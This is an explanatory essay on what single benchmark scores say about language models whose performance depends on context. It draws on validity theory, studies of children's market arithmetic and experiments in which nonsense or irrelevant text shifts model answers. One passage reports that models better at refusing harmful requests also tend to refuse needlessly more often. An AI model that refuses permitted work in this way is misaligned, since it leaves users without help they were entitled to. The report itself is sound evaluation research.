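# Whether single benchmark scores adequately describe AI systems whose behaviour depends on context

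## What does a benchmark score tell us about an AI system?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks yield one number, typically the percentage of tasks that a system completed correctly, and developers, buyers and regulators treat such numbers as short summaries of what a system can do. Some summaries condense even more, by merging many benchmarks into one index or by describing a system with a trait word such as "safe" or "agreeable". Yet the same system can perform better or worse, or behave differently, on the same task when its *context* changes. Context includes the wording of a question, the surrounding text, the subject matter, the test setup and the user. The more a system's behaviour depends on context, the less clear it is what a single number describes.

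Benchmarks have influenced AI research as well as measured it. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a 1987 speech benchmark, on which the leading AI systems failed to beat simple statistical methods, helped cause a long slump in funding, and how a neural network's 2012 win on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, started the revival. Each of those benchmarks tested one concrete task. A large language model, a system trained to continue text, can attempt any task that can be put into words, so newer benchmarks use particular tasks as evidence of broad abilities such as reasoning, and their scores support those broader conclusions less directly.

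### From items to an index

A benchmark score is based on a model's answers to *items*, the individual questions or tasks in the benchmark. In GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, each item is a short word problem with a numerical answer. The evaluator places the item in a prompt template, a fixed text that might include instructions to reason step by step and finish with a bare number. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and software draws one token according to those probabilities. This repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens.

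The answer is therefore a sample, and a second attempt at the same item may produce a different one. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, where the software should always choose the most likely token. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, attributes this variation to causes such as the way a provider batches requests.

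Evaluators then grade the model's answers. For GSM8K, a program checks whether the model's number exactly matches the correct one. When many answers could be right, evaluators often have a second language model grade the response against a written rubric, preferably after comparing a sample of its grades with human ones. Either method can produce wrong grades. For example, an exact-match program may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format.

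The last step within a benchmark is averaging. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if attempt *j* at item *i* is correct and 0 otherwise. With *n* items and *k* attempts at each, the usual score is

*S* = (1/*nk*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

which is simply the proportion of correct attempts. But evaluators also use other rules, and the choice matters a good deal. Suppose that a model has a one-in-five chance of solving an item at each attempt and makes five independent attempts. Its expected score under the formula is 20%. If a single success among the five is enough (evaluators call this rule pass@5), the chance of passing is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If at least three of the five answers must be correct, it is about 6%. Nothing about the model differs between these three figures.

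An index averages scores across benchmarks, just as a benchmark averages scores across items, but someone has to choose how much weight each benchmark gets. If a model scores 80 on a benchmark of 900 items and 40 on another of 100 items, pooling all the items gives 76, while counting the two benchmarks equally gives 60. Some capability indices fit a statistical model to the scores instead of averaging them, but their results still depend on the choice of benchmarks.

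A benchmark score describes how a model performs in a particular *setup*, and much of the result depends on that setup. The setup includes the prompt template, any tools such as a calculator or a web browser, the agent software that lets a model act in a loop (its scaffold or harness), the sampling settings and the provider that runs the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

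### Capability and propensity

A *capability* is what a system can do under suitable conditions, and a *propensity* is what it tends to do when it has several options. For example, the ability to write a convincing fraudulent email is a capability, while the tendency to write one for a stranger who asks is a propensity.

An evaluator who wants to measure a capability tries to create suitable conditions for it, such as clearer instructions or more room to reason. This is called capability elicitation. Evaluators should tune these conditions on different questions from those used for the reported score, since otherwise the prompt may fit only the test questions. Even then, a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the setup failed to bring it out.

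Tuning the setup towards the best result would defeat the purpose of measuring a propensity, because what matters is how the system behaves under the conditions users create. The average may also be the wrong statistic, since a system that gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a thousand has an excellent mean score, even though that one conversation matters to anyone assessing the risk.

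### Record, prediction, description

Consider the statement that a model scores 70%. It has at least three readings, and people slide from one to another without noticing.

A benchmark score of 70% can be read as a record, a prediction or a description. The *record* is that the model got 70% of the test items right in this setup. Accepting it requires accurate logs, a correct answer key and a grader that works. The *prediction* is that the model will do about as well on new items or in new settings. This also requires that the tested items resemble the new ones in whatever affects performance, and that the model was not trained on the test items. The *description* is that the model has an ability, such as mathematical reasoning, or a trait, such as honesty, which is a disposition said to hold across situations. A description implies predictions about untested settings, so it requires all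 the evidence that those predictions do, plus evidence that the score depends on the ability or trait and not on something else that produces the same answers.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those. This is close to the distinction between record and prediction. The best estimate of both may be the same number, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is less certain because the benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have written. NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, notes that two models may therefore differ significantly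 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer with new questions may then have no firm reason to prefer the model with the higher score.

Even generalized accuracy supports only predictions about new questions of the same sort. It does not show how well a system that answers exam questions will do office work, where the wording, tools and users all differ.

### Two models with the same average

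An average can leave out a lot even when every score in it is accurate. In an invented example, two models work in four settings, such as subject areas or user groups, and the evaluator weights the settings equally.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Models A and B have the same average score across the settings. But if 70% of a customer's use falls in settings 1 and 2, A averages 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78 for that customer. If only 30% does, A averages 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62. B averages 70 in both cases. In general, if *p* is the share of use in A's strong settings, A averages 50 + 40*p*, which is higher than B's average whenever *p* exceeds one half. But a customer who needs at least 60 in every setting should choose B whatever *p* is, because A scores only 50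 in its weak settings.

The average of 70 accurately records both models' results. It correctly predicts A's performance for a customer only if the customer's use matches the evaluator's weights. It is also a rather odd description of A, since A does not score 70 in any setting.

Tasks with equal average scores can also differ in consistency. NIST describes two tasks on which a group of real models averaged roughly 83%: word problems about small tables, and logical arguments to classify as valid or invalid. Performance varied more from question to question on the table problems, while repeated results on the same question varied more on the logical arguments. The average doesn't show that asking again is a more useful check on the logical arguments than on the table problems.

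### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced the gap between a score and a description, because they want to measure qualities such as intelligence or extraversion that nobody can observe directly. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales in this respect, and describes a process that Wallach and colleagues proposed in 2025. It begins with a background concept, such as the loose everyday idea of reasoning. Researchers turn this into a systematised concept, an explicit statement of what counts as reasoning, then design a measurement instrument for that concept and use it to obtain measurements. If they skip the explicit statement, they have nothing definite to check the instrument against.

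According to one influential account in validity theory, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies to machine learning, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted or used, not of the test itself. A benchmark therefore can't be classed as valid or invalid once and for all. Anyone who draws an inference from a score has to state that inference and the conditions under which it holds. The same set of mathematics problems can support a sound record of how a system performed and a fair prediction of how it will perform, but not any claim about reasoning in general.

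*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often benchmark makers justify their interpretation of the scores. The search began with 46,114 articles from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Filtering titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire about what the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

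Of these articles, 78.2% defined the quality they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned contested notions, such as "harmlessness", with several rival definitions or no clear one. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most cases a reader could not tell whether one model's lead over another exceeded chance. And 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, which could be as little as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better.

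How a benchmark's items are chosen affects how well its scores predict performance on other tasks. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks reviewed drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks, while 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict performance with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

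These percentages need some caution. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which may matter a great deal in practice. Most importantly, it measures what authors reported, and a benchmark can be a good measure even if its authors never argued that it was.

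The review ends with eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the quality they want to measure, measure only that quality, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of any reused data, prepare for items leaking into training data, compare models with statistical methods, analyse errors, and argue explicitly for validity. Little of this is new to science, and Bean, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, cites an academic reviewer who called the recommendations "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper". Bean and colleagues apply them to GSM8K and consider it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school problems. But scores fell significantly on a fresh set of similar questions, probably because the originals had leaked into training data. They also ask for more clarity where the interpretation stretches from "math problems"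 to "logical reasoning".

### Do the labels fit the scores?

Researchers can also check whether benchmarks measure what their names imply by comparing how they rank models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, their rankings should be similar, and should agree more with each other than with the rankings from a test of reasoning. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the quality their makers named, and compared the rankings on the 48 whose results they judged usable.

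Capability benchmarks ranked models similarly even when they tested different abilities. Rankings on knowledge tests matched rankings on reasoning tests about as closely as they matched rankings on other knowledge tests, so there is little basis for calling a model strong in reasoning as distinct from knowledge. Among benchmarks of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, correlations within the same group were often near zero or negative. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to be worse at avoiding needless refusals, so a single "safety" score that included both would combine two negatively correlated measures.

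A benchmark's label can mislead readers about what it measures. In a typical item from BBQ, a bias benchmark, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that one cannot tell. A model might choose John out of prejudice or because it reasons poorly about what the passage implies, and the accuracy score does not distinguish between the two. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In a regression on tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format also predicted agreement between two benchmarks more strongly than testing for the same quality did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

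Weak agreement between benchmarks does not by itself prove that they measure badly, since "bias" may cover several distinct things, each of which some benchmark measures well. Desai and colleagues also concede that a composite can be legitimate even when its parts do not correlate, and mention the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition. The Apgar score is useful because it informs a particular decision, whether the baby needs help, and its five parts bear on that decision. An AI index could be useful in the same way, but someone defending an index of AI safety on these grounds would have to say which decision it informs and why its weights suit that decision. The customer choosing between models A and B was missing this information.

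## What did studies of people find about ability in different settings?

A customer choosing between two AI systems with the same average score needs to know where each one works well. By the 1980s, anthropologists and psychologists had reached a similar conclusion about people after watching adults and children do arithmetic in shops, markets and warehouses. Their findings became evidence for *situated cognition*, the view that what people know and how they think depend partly on the activity and surroundings in which they learn and act.

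*Situated Cognition and the Culture of Learning* (1989) is one of the best-known statements of the view, though Brown, Collins and Duguid describe their argument in it as deliberately speculative. The paper begins with research by Miller and Gildea on vocabulary. The average 17-year-old has learned about 5,000 words a year by listening, talking and reading. A class that works from dictionary definitions has time for only 100 to 200 words a year, and its pupils write sentences such as "Mrs. Morrow stimulated the soup." The pupil who wrote that had presumably read a definition of "stimulate" that mentions stirring, and might well pass a test on the definition.

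Brown and colleagues conclude that a concept resembles a tool. Someone may own a pocket knife with a hook for removing stones from horses' hooves, and talk sensibly about hooves and stones, without knowing how to use the hook. Similarly, a student may pass exams in a subject without being able to use its concepts in practice. Clancey (1995), in *A Tutorial on Situated Learning*, states the theory more broadly, saying that every idea and every action is a generalisation that a person adapts to their current surroundings. This view leaves little room for a fixed stock of knowledge that a test could measure.

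### Sums in the market and on paper

The most famous evidence comes from Brazil, where Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985) went to open-air markets as customers, bought unusual quantities of fruit and vegetables from child sellers and asked for the prices. They then gave the same children the same sums as school exercises. Lave (1985), in *Introduction*, draws on earlier reports by the team and gives the sellers' accuracy as 99% in the market and 74% on the school-like test. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, describe the tiny sample as five street vendors with a mean age of 11.

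Lave directed the Adult Math Project in California, the subject of her later book *Cognition in Practice* (1988). Michael Murtaugh, a member of the project, observed supermarket shoppers working out which of two items was the better buy. Over 65 purchases, 98% of their calculations were arithmetically correct. The shoppers averaged 59% on school-like tests with problems that the researchers had designed to be comparable. Lave counts purchases rather than shoppers, so the 98% may come from rather few people. She also cites Sylvia Scribner's study of a commercial dairy, where warehouse workers with about six years of schooling made no errors while Scribner watched them fill orders, but scored 64% on a test.

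People also calculated differently in the two situations. On tests they tried to use the procedures they had learned at school, even when they no longer remembered them well enough to finish. At work they invented units that suited the job. Dairy workers counted in cases, and tailors in Liberia measured cloth in "trousers' worth". Brown and colleagues retell a case of Lave's about a man on a diet programme who needed three-quarters of the two-thirds of a cup of cottage cheese that the programme allowed. He filled a measuring cup to the two-thirds mark, turned the cheese out onto a board, patted it into a circle, marked a cross on it and removed one quarter. This left the right amount, without his having to multiply ¾ by ⅔ to get half a cup.

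The percentages somewhat exaggerate the difference between settings, for two reasons. First, Lave reports that people in everyday situations often made mistakes and corrected them before deciding, and the high figures are for their final answers. A written test usually marks the answer that the person hands in, so the scoring rules differ, much as they do between a single attempt and pass@5. Second, shoppers chose their own problems. According to Lave, they narrowed the options to two on other grounds and then calculated to justify a choice, and they took up a problem only when they could already see roughly how to solve it. The figures may therefore leave out awkward comparisons. The Brazilian researchers avoided this problem by choosing the quantities themselves, but they studied only five children.

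### A larger study in India

Banerjee and colleagues used a similar design with 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and added 471 children from nearby schools with no selling experience. In Kolkata, interviewers posed as customers. One might ask the price of 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram, then of 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then the total, and pay with a 200-rupee note. The correct answers were 16, 21 and 37 rupees, with 163 rupees in change, and most children worked them out in their heads. Of 201 children, between 95% and 98% were right by their second try in each of three purchases.

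The interviewers then revealed who they were and gave the same children a standard numeracy test. Only 54% could subtract one two-digit number from another, and 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit. The written format was not the main obstacle, since only 3% solved a similar division problem when an interviewer read it aloud. Among the 400 working children who took part in Delhi, at least 96% got each purchase right, but 15% solved the written division.

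The schoolchildren in Delhi had different strengths. The first two rows below come from one survey, and the last two come from a later survey of different children. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Children working in markets | School children |
|---|---|---|
| Written division, paper allowed | 15 | 56 |
| Imagined sales, paper allowed, one correction allowed | 76 | 96 |
| Spoken subtraction and division, paper allowed | 45 | 59 |
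| Market word problem, no paper, first attempt | 36 | 1 |

In the word problem, the child has to say how much money a boy has left after he takes 200 rupees to market and buys two vegetables. Banerjee and colleagues chose it because it puts a task that working children know into a format that school children know.

On a single arithmetic test, the school children would score higher than the working children if the examiner allowed paper, and lower if not. The table also shows that the school children did better than the sellers even on market problems, in the form of imagined sales, as long as they had paper and plenty of time. In a pretend market with the same advantages, between 51% and 69% of them found the amount due. When the researchers repeated the pretend market with a time limit, no paper and problems matched in difficulty to real sales, 10% gave the correct change. A setting combines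 several conditions, and here paper and time seem to have mattered at least as much as whether the problems were about selling vegetables.

In a more controlled comparison in the study, Banerjee and colleagues randomly gave children either bare spoken sums or sums with the same numbers attached to a concrete situation. The working children solved 64% of the bare sums and 72% of the concrete ones, while the school children solved 78% and 73%. These effects are real but far smaller than the drop from 97% to 15% between selling and written division. Much of that drop probably occurs because sellers rarely need long division. Subtraction allows a fairer comparison because sellers can use it to give change, though they can also count up from the price. About half of the Delhi sellers solved the written subtractions, and nearly all gave the right change.

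### Does learning transfer between settings?

One could draw a moderate conclusion from these studies or a much stronger one. The moderate claim is that performance depends on the setting, so anyone who wants to know how a person will do in a setting should test them there, or somewhere similar in the ways that matter. The strong claim is that ability belongs to a person in a particular setting rather than to the person alone. The moderate claim is about what evidence to gather, so someone can accept it and still think that people keep their abilities as they move between settings.

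In May 1996, three cognitive scientists, John Anderson, Lynne Reder and Herbert Simon, published a critique of situated learning in the journal *Educational Researcher*. Viadero (1996) reported in *Debate Over How Children Learn is Reignited* that the critique had revived the argument. They give their reasons at greater length in *Applications and Misapplications of Cognitive Psychology to Mathematics Education*. They fully accept that one cannot describe what a person could do without referring to the situation, but they deny that knowledge is therefore tied to the situation in which the person acquired it.

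They argue that the studies of Brazilian sellers and Californian shoppers show at most that skills practised in daily life do not carry over to school exercises, not that classroom arithmetic is useless in a shop. They also point to plain cases of *transfer*, the use of something learned in one situation in another. People who can read can do so nearly anywhere. Divers who learned material on land remembered some of it under water, though with difficulty. When Singley and Anderson taught people several text editors in turn, the learners picked up each new editor faster the more procedural steps it shared with the earlier ones, even if the editors looked very different. School achievement also has a modest or large correlation with performance at work after researchers allow for general ability.

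On this account, transfer varies, and researchers can partly predict it from what two tasks have in common, how much the learner has practised and whether anything signals that the old skill applies. *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, Saxe's study of children who sold sweets, is consistent with this account. Sellers used their street methods on school problems, and those who had been to school made limited use of school mathematics in their trade.

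The Indian study fills the gap that Anderson and colleagues had noticed by also testing whether school learning carries over to the market, with mixed results. Schooling was enough for solving imagined sales on paper, but not for solving them quickly in the head. Among the working children, those still in school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the market word problem. This comparison is only suggestive, because children who stay in school may differ in other ways from those who leave. The paper's title flatly denies transfer, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

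James Greeno replied to the critique in 1997, defending situated cognition. According to *A Critique of Situated Cognition*, the Mathematical Association of America's summary of the exchange, he did not mainly take issue with his critics. His title, *On Claims That Answer the Wrong Questions*, suggests he thought they were addressing the wrong questions. Other defenders of situated cognition have said that they object to transfer as a metaphor, which treats knowledge as a thing people carry from place to place, and that they never denied that people improve from one experience to the next. If that is their position, the studies of text editors and divers do not refute it, but it also gives no reason to expect failure in a new setting. Someone who wants to know what a test score predicts needs an answer to the critics' question of how much carries over and under what conditions.

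### Competence and performance

A seller who fails a written subtraction problem may be unable to subtract, or may be able to subtract but fail to show it. Psychologists and linguists distinguish *competence*, a person's underlying knowledge or ability, from *performance*, what the person does on a given occasion. This distinction allows a rival interpretation of all the research on settings, that ability may stay constant even though people don't show it in some settings.

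Philosophers discuss a similar case, in which a fragile glass packed in soft wrapping does not break when dropped but is still as fragile as ever. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, recall the same kind of problem in animal research. Experimenters long failed to find signs of sophisticated thinking in animals because they tested them with cues and conditions quite unlike those of the animals' own environments.

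Removing a suspected obstacle and testing again can help show whether people lack an ability or have it but fail to use it. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment by Gick and Holyoak in which people had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to send weak rays from several directions so that they meet at the tumour. About 10% of people found it unaided, compared with about 30% of those who had first read a story about a general who sends small groups of soldiers along several roads to converge on a fortress. When the experimenters suggested using the story, the success rate rose greatly. Many of those who had failed must therefore have had the knowledge they needed but not thought of applying it.

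Banerjee and colleagues tried the same approach with the Delhi children and got a different result. Paying working children for correct answers made no detectable difference. Children who heard encouraging words or started with a round of market problems reported less stress, though the drop was clear in only one of the three treated groups. None of the groups did better at abstract subtraction, and the confidence intervals allow for an improvement of at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. So nerves and lack of effort are poor explanations of the sellers' difficulties with school problems. A hint to imagine an abstract problem in a concrete context lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points, and a hint to round the numbers raised it by 1, both within the range of chance.

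This is decent evidence that many of the children could not reliably do subtraction or division in the form that schools teach, although they could subtract sums of money in a sale. The term "competence in arithmetic" is too broad to describe either ability.

The distinction can also become an excuse, because a defender of the hidden ability can suggest another obstacle each time a researcher removes one, until the hypothesis no longer predicts anything. It is more useful to name the obstacle in advance and predict how much the score should rise without it. Successes need the same scrutiny as failures, since a person may get the right answer without having the ability in question. The interviewers in India therefore asked for unusual quantities, whose prices the children could not have memorised, and noted who used a calculator (one child in Delhi) or had help (2%).

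### Does ability belong to the agent alone?

Barack and Jaegle defend the strong claim for people, animals and AI systems. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully and argue that it properly belongs to an agent together with its context. They compare this to a simple circuit, in which a battery, a wire and a socket, properly connected, will light any bulb screwed into the socket. None of the three can do so alone, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to the whole circuit.

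Barack and Jaegle propose a test for deciding where the owner of a disposition begins and ends. Something else may prevent a thing from showing a disposition it has, as wrapping can keep a fragile glass from breaking, but the thing itself cannot be what prevents it. So if a supposed owner fails in the relevant circumstances and nothing is interfering, either it lacks the disposition or the investigator has drawn its boundary too narrowly. They apply this test to three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto reaches a museum in Manhattan slowly, by wandering through a regular grid of streets. Notto gets there efficiently by using a notebook. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and cannot find his car. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the notebook and the street grid are parts of what navigates, because agents generally fail without suitable surroundings.

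They raise a serious objection themselves. A plant needs carbon dioxide to make oxygen, but nobody thinks the carbon dioxide in the air is part of the plant. By the same reasoning, Otto's notebook would not be part of what is intelligent just because he needs it. They answer that only the parts of the context specific to a type of task should be included. Oxygen is excluded because Otto needs it for everything he does, while the street grid is included because it helps with navigation in particular. They admit that this rule will not settle every case.

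The argument seems too weak to support the strong claim. One can instead say that Otto himself has a disposition to find his way *where streets form a grid*. This makes the condition part of the ability's description, while the ability still belongs to Otto. Both descriptions predict the same journeys, so no test result could favour one over the other. Barack and Jaegle partly concede this when they say they would be content for someone to identify agents with what they call agents-in-contexts.

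Their theory also does not specify which changes of context matter. If every change produced a new owner of intelligence, Otto in the morning and Otto in the evening would be different cases. To avoid this, they distinguish changes that leave the agent-in-context the same from changes that produce a new one, but they decline to say which are which. Testers must therefore find out by experiment whether a reworded question counts as a new context, just as they would under the moderate claim.

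They also hold that intelligence is *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale exists for comparing different agents in different contexts. But they accept that Otto navigates better with a notebook than without one, given some measure such as the number of successful trips. A benchmark provides such a measure and can hold the setup fixed. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out comparing two models in one setup, only claiming that one is more intelligent without specifying a task or setting.

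Someone still has to decide which settings count when judging ability. Lave complains that theories of learning treat a person's best performance at school as the proper measure of general arithmetic, and notes that her participants apologised for not doing "real math" even as they got their sums right. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) calls intelligence a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates, and argues that every definition of human-level AI involves a judgement about which tasks are worth doing. For example, some definitions count only economically valuable work, and some leave out physical tasks.

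### From people to AI systems

The moderate claim applies to AI with little change. So do the precautions of matching the problems, applying the same scoring rule in each setting, checking for outside help, and removing suspected obstacles one at a time. Capability elicitation is the same procedure as giving hints and encouragement in Delhi.

People's surroundings can reduce how much they have to remember or work out. A cook who can see whether the eggs are broken doesn't have to remember. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) brought this idea into AI with a formal theory of how customs and the arrangement of objects reduce what an agent has to compute. Files and saved notes can serve a similar purpose for a language model that acts through tools, so a test that removes them may poorly predict how the model performs with them. Whoever reports the score should say which tools, files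 and notes were available, whether they attribute the ability to the model alone or to the model and its surroundings together.

The explanation of the human results applies less well to language models. The sellers learned their methods through long practice in one place, and the school children learned theirs from lessons. A language model has no such working life. It learned from text about both markets and classrooms, and ordinary use does not change its parameters, the stored numbers that training adjusts. A model may still perform better in one setting than another because its training text contains far more of one format. But that would be a different cause, so the sellers' results do not show which settings a model will handle badly.

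A model's context also consists mostly of text. Unless it is connected to a robot, a model cannot solve a problem by handling objects, such as by patting cottage cheese into a circle, so some of the most striking human strategies have no direct counterpart. But working in text also makes it easier to test the effect of context. Moving a child from a market stall to a written test changes the format, the type of sum and the stakes together, while a tester can change a single phrase in a model's prompt. Researchers have tested language models this way by putting mathematics problems into stories.

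The other advantage is that a tester can run a model again from the same starting point. A child who has solved a problem once remembers it, and may be tired or more confident by the next. Banerjee and colleagues therefore had to give bare and concrete sums to different random groups. A model with its memory features off and its version fixed can attempt both forms of a problem without either attempt affecting the other. The tester can also repeat each form many times to see how much the answers vary by chance.

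Benchmark results are harder to generalise than the Indian findings, which are averages over hundreds of children who each solved a few problems and so support conclusions about similar children. A benchmark usually gives hundreds of problems to one model. However exact the comparison, a gap between two settings is then a fact about that model, and the tester has to check for it again in the next one.

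## Does rewording a task or changing its subject matter change how well a model does?

Researchers have tested language models by putting irrelevant text before a question, retelling mathematics problems as stories, and changing wording and layout. A lower score after such a change may mean that the model handles the new version worse, but chance and grading errors also affect scores. Some experiments separate these causes much better than others.

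### Meaningless text before the question

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put nonsense in front of benchmark questions. They generated random strings of three to eight letters, removed those that resembled common English words, and joined the rest into ten passages of 10,000 tokens each. The model received a passage as a separate message just before the question. The passage contained no facts or instructions, so a reader could ignore it.

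The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). Eight models answered every question 20 times without a nonsense passage and 20 times with one, using each passage twice. Another language model graded the answers.

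Average scores mostly stayed close to where they had been. For gpt-5.5, an OpenAI model, the average moved by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks. Results on single questions were less steady, and Zhang and colleagues define two measures to capture this. Let Δᵢ be the model's accuracy on question *i* with the nonsense minus its accuracy without it. The change in the benchmark score is the mean of the Δᵢ. *Instability* is the mean of their absolute values,

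*I* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

so gains and losses both add to it. *Worst-tail degradation* is the average loss among the 10% of questions that lost most. An invented benchmark of ten questions shows how far these can diverge from the score (all figures are percentages of correct answers):

| Question | Without nonsense | With nonsense | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 40 | −50 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | +40 |
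| 3 | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| 4 to 10 | any | same as without | 0 |

The average change is zero. Instability is (50 + 40 + 10)/10 = 10 points, and worst-tail degradation is 50 points, because question 1 alone makes up the worst tenth of the ten questions.

Chance makes both measures positive even when the nonsense has no effect. If a model answers a question correctly half the time with or without the nonsense, its accuracy in two sets of 20 attempts will still differ by about 12.5 points on average. These differences roughly cancel in a mean, but their absolute values don't, and the worst 10% of questions will include the unluckiest ones. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this with sham experiments, in which they drew both the "with" and the "without" answers at random from those the model gave without nonsense. They computed the two measures for 1,000 such experiments and subtracted the averages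 from the real results. For gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, this lowered instability from 6.7 to 4.6 points and worst-tail degradation from 36.8 to 26.2.

After the correction, instability reached 13.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and worst-tail degradation reached 53.2 points for Mistral-Large-3, both on GPQA-Diamond. Gemini is a poor example of a steady average, since its score rose by 8.5 points in the same test. Mistral's result fits the title better because its average fell by only 3.0 points while its accuracy on the worst tenth of questions fell by more than half. Among the models that ran without reasoning, gpt-5.5 was the most stable, with instability of at most 4.9 points and worst-tail degradation of at most 12.2.

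The changes in accuracy on individual questions were uncorrelated between models (the average correlation on MMLU-Pro was 0.00), so there was no common set of troublesome questions for benchmark makers to repair or drop. Noise does not explain this, because each model's own changes were fairly repeatable. When Zhang and colleagues split a model's attempts into two halves and computed the changes from each, the halves correlated at 0.73 on average. Ambiguity in a question did not predict whether gpt-5.4's accuracy on it would change. The model's uncertainty about the question predicted this modestly, correlating at 0.21 with the size of the change and almost not at all with its direction.

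In one simpler case, the effect had a consistent direction. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked small models yes-or-no questions about images and added an unrelated passage. They measured each answer by its margin, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so a positive margin means "yes". For one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on a test of which objects an image contains, the passage changed the margin to about 0.55 times its original value, minus 1.05. A confident "yes" with a margin of 3 therefore stays a "yes", at 0.6, while a hesitant one at 1.5 becomes a "no", at about −0.2.

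If a model becomes more inclined to answer "no", its accuracy rises on questions whose answer is "no" and falls on the others, so its average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. On another of the image benchmarks, InternVL3's accuracy rose by half a point although 5.6% of its answers flipped. In most of the tests, though, accuracy fell. It is unknown whether a similar shift explains the results on longer text questions.

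Because people don't normally send chatbots pages of random letters, Zhang and colleagues repeated the nonsense experiment on gpt-5.4 with random web pages, random real tokens and a conversation in which the model had just answered other questions. All three produced instability, the conversation most of all. An AI agent that reads long files and logs before each small decision is in a similar situation. Even ten tokens of nonsense had a noticeable effect.

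The models' settings are a more serious limitation. Many current models can write out their working before they answer, and users can choose how much effort they spend on this. Zhang and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could and otherwise chose the lowest setting. When they raised gpt-5.4 from no reasoning to a low level, both measures fell sharply, and its average on MMLU-Pro rose from 81.2% to 87.9%. Asking the older gpt-4.1 to reason step by step cut its worst-tail degradation on that benchmark from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Raising the effort further did not steadily improve results, and some questions were still badly affected. At high effort, gpt-5.4 made few calculation mistakes but still sometimes solved a different problem from the one asked. The 53.2-point figure therefore overstates the problem for anyone who runs a strong model with reasoning on.

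Better average scores don't guarantee more stability. During its final training to follow instructions, Google's Gemma-4-12B improved from 58.5% to 78.5% on MMLU, an older relative of MMLU-Pro, but its worst-tail degradation rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

### Mathematics problems as stories

Subject matter affects how people reason, even about logic. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true. The argument is invalid, since the same reasoning would show that dogs are flowers. Psychologists call this a *content effect*. People reason more reliably when what they know about the world supports the correct inference. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues gave logic problems to people and to the language models of the time, and reported in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*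 (2022) that the models showed many of the same patterns.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists later studies that extended the finding to more kinds of inference. But content does not strongly influence models in every task. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), emotional stories had little influence on models that had explicit rules to apply, although other research has found that models are easily influenced when they judge open-ended work.

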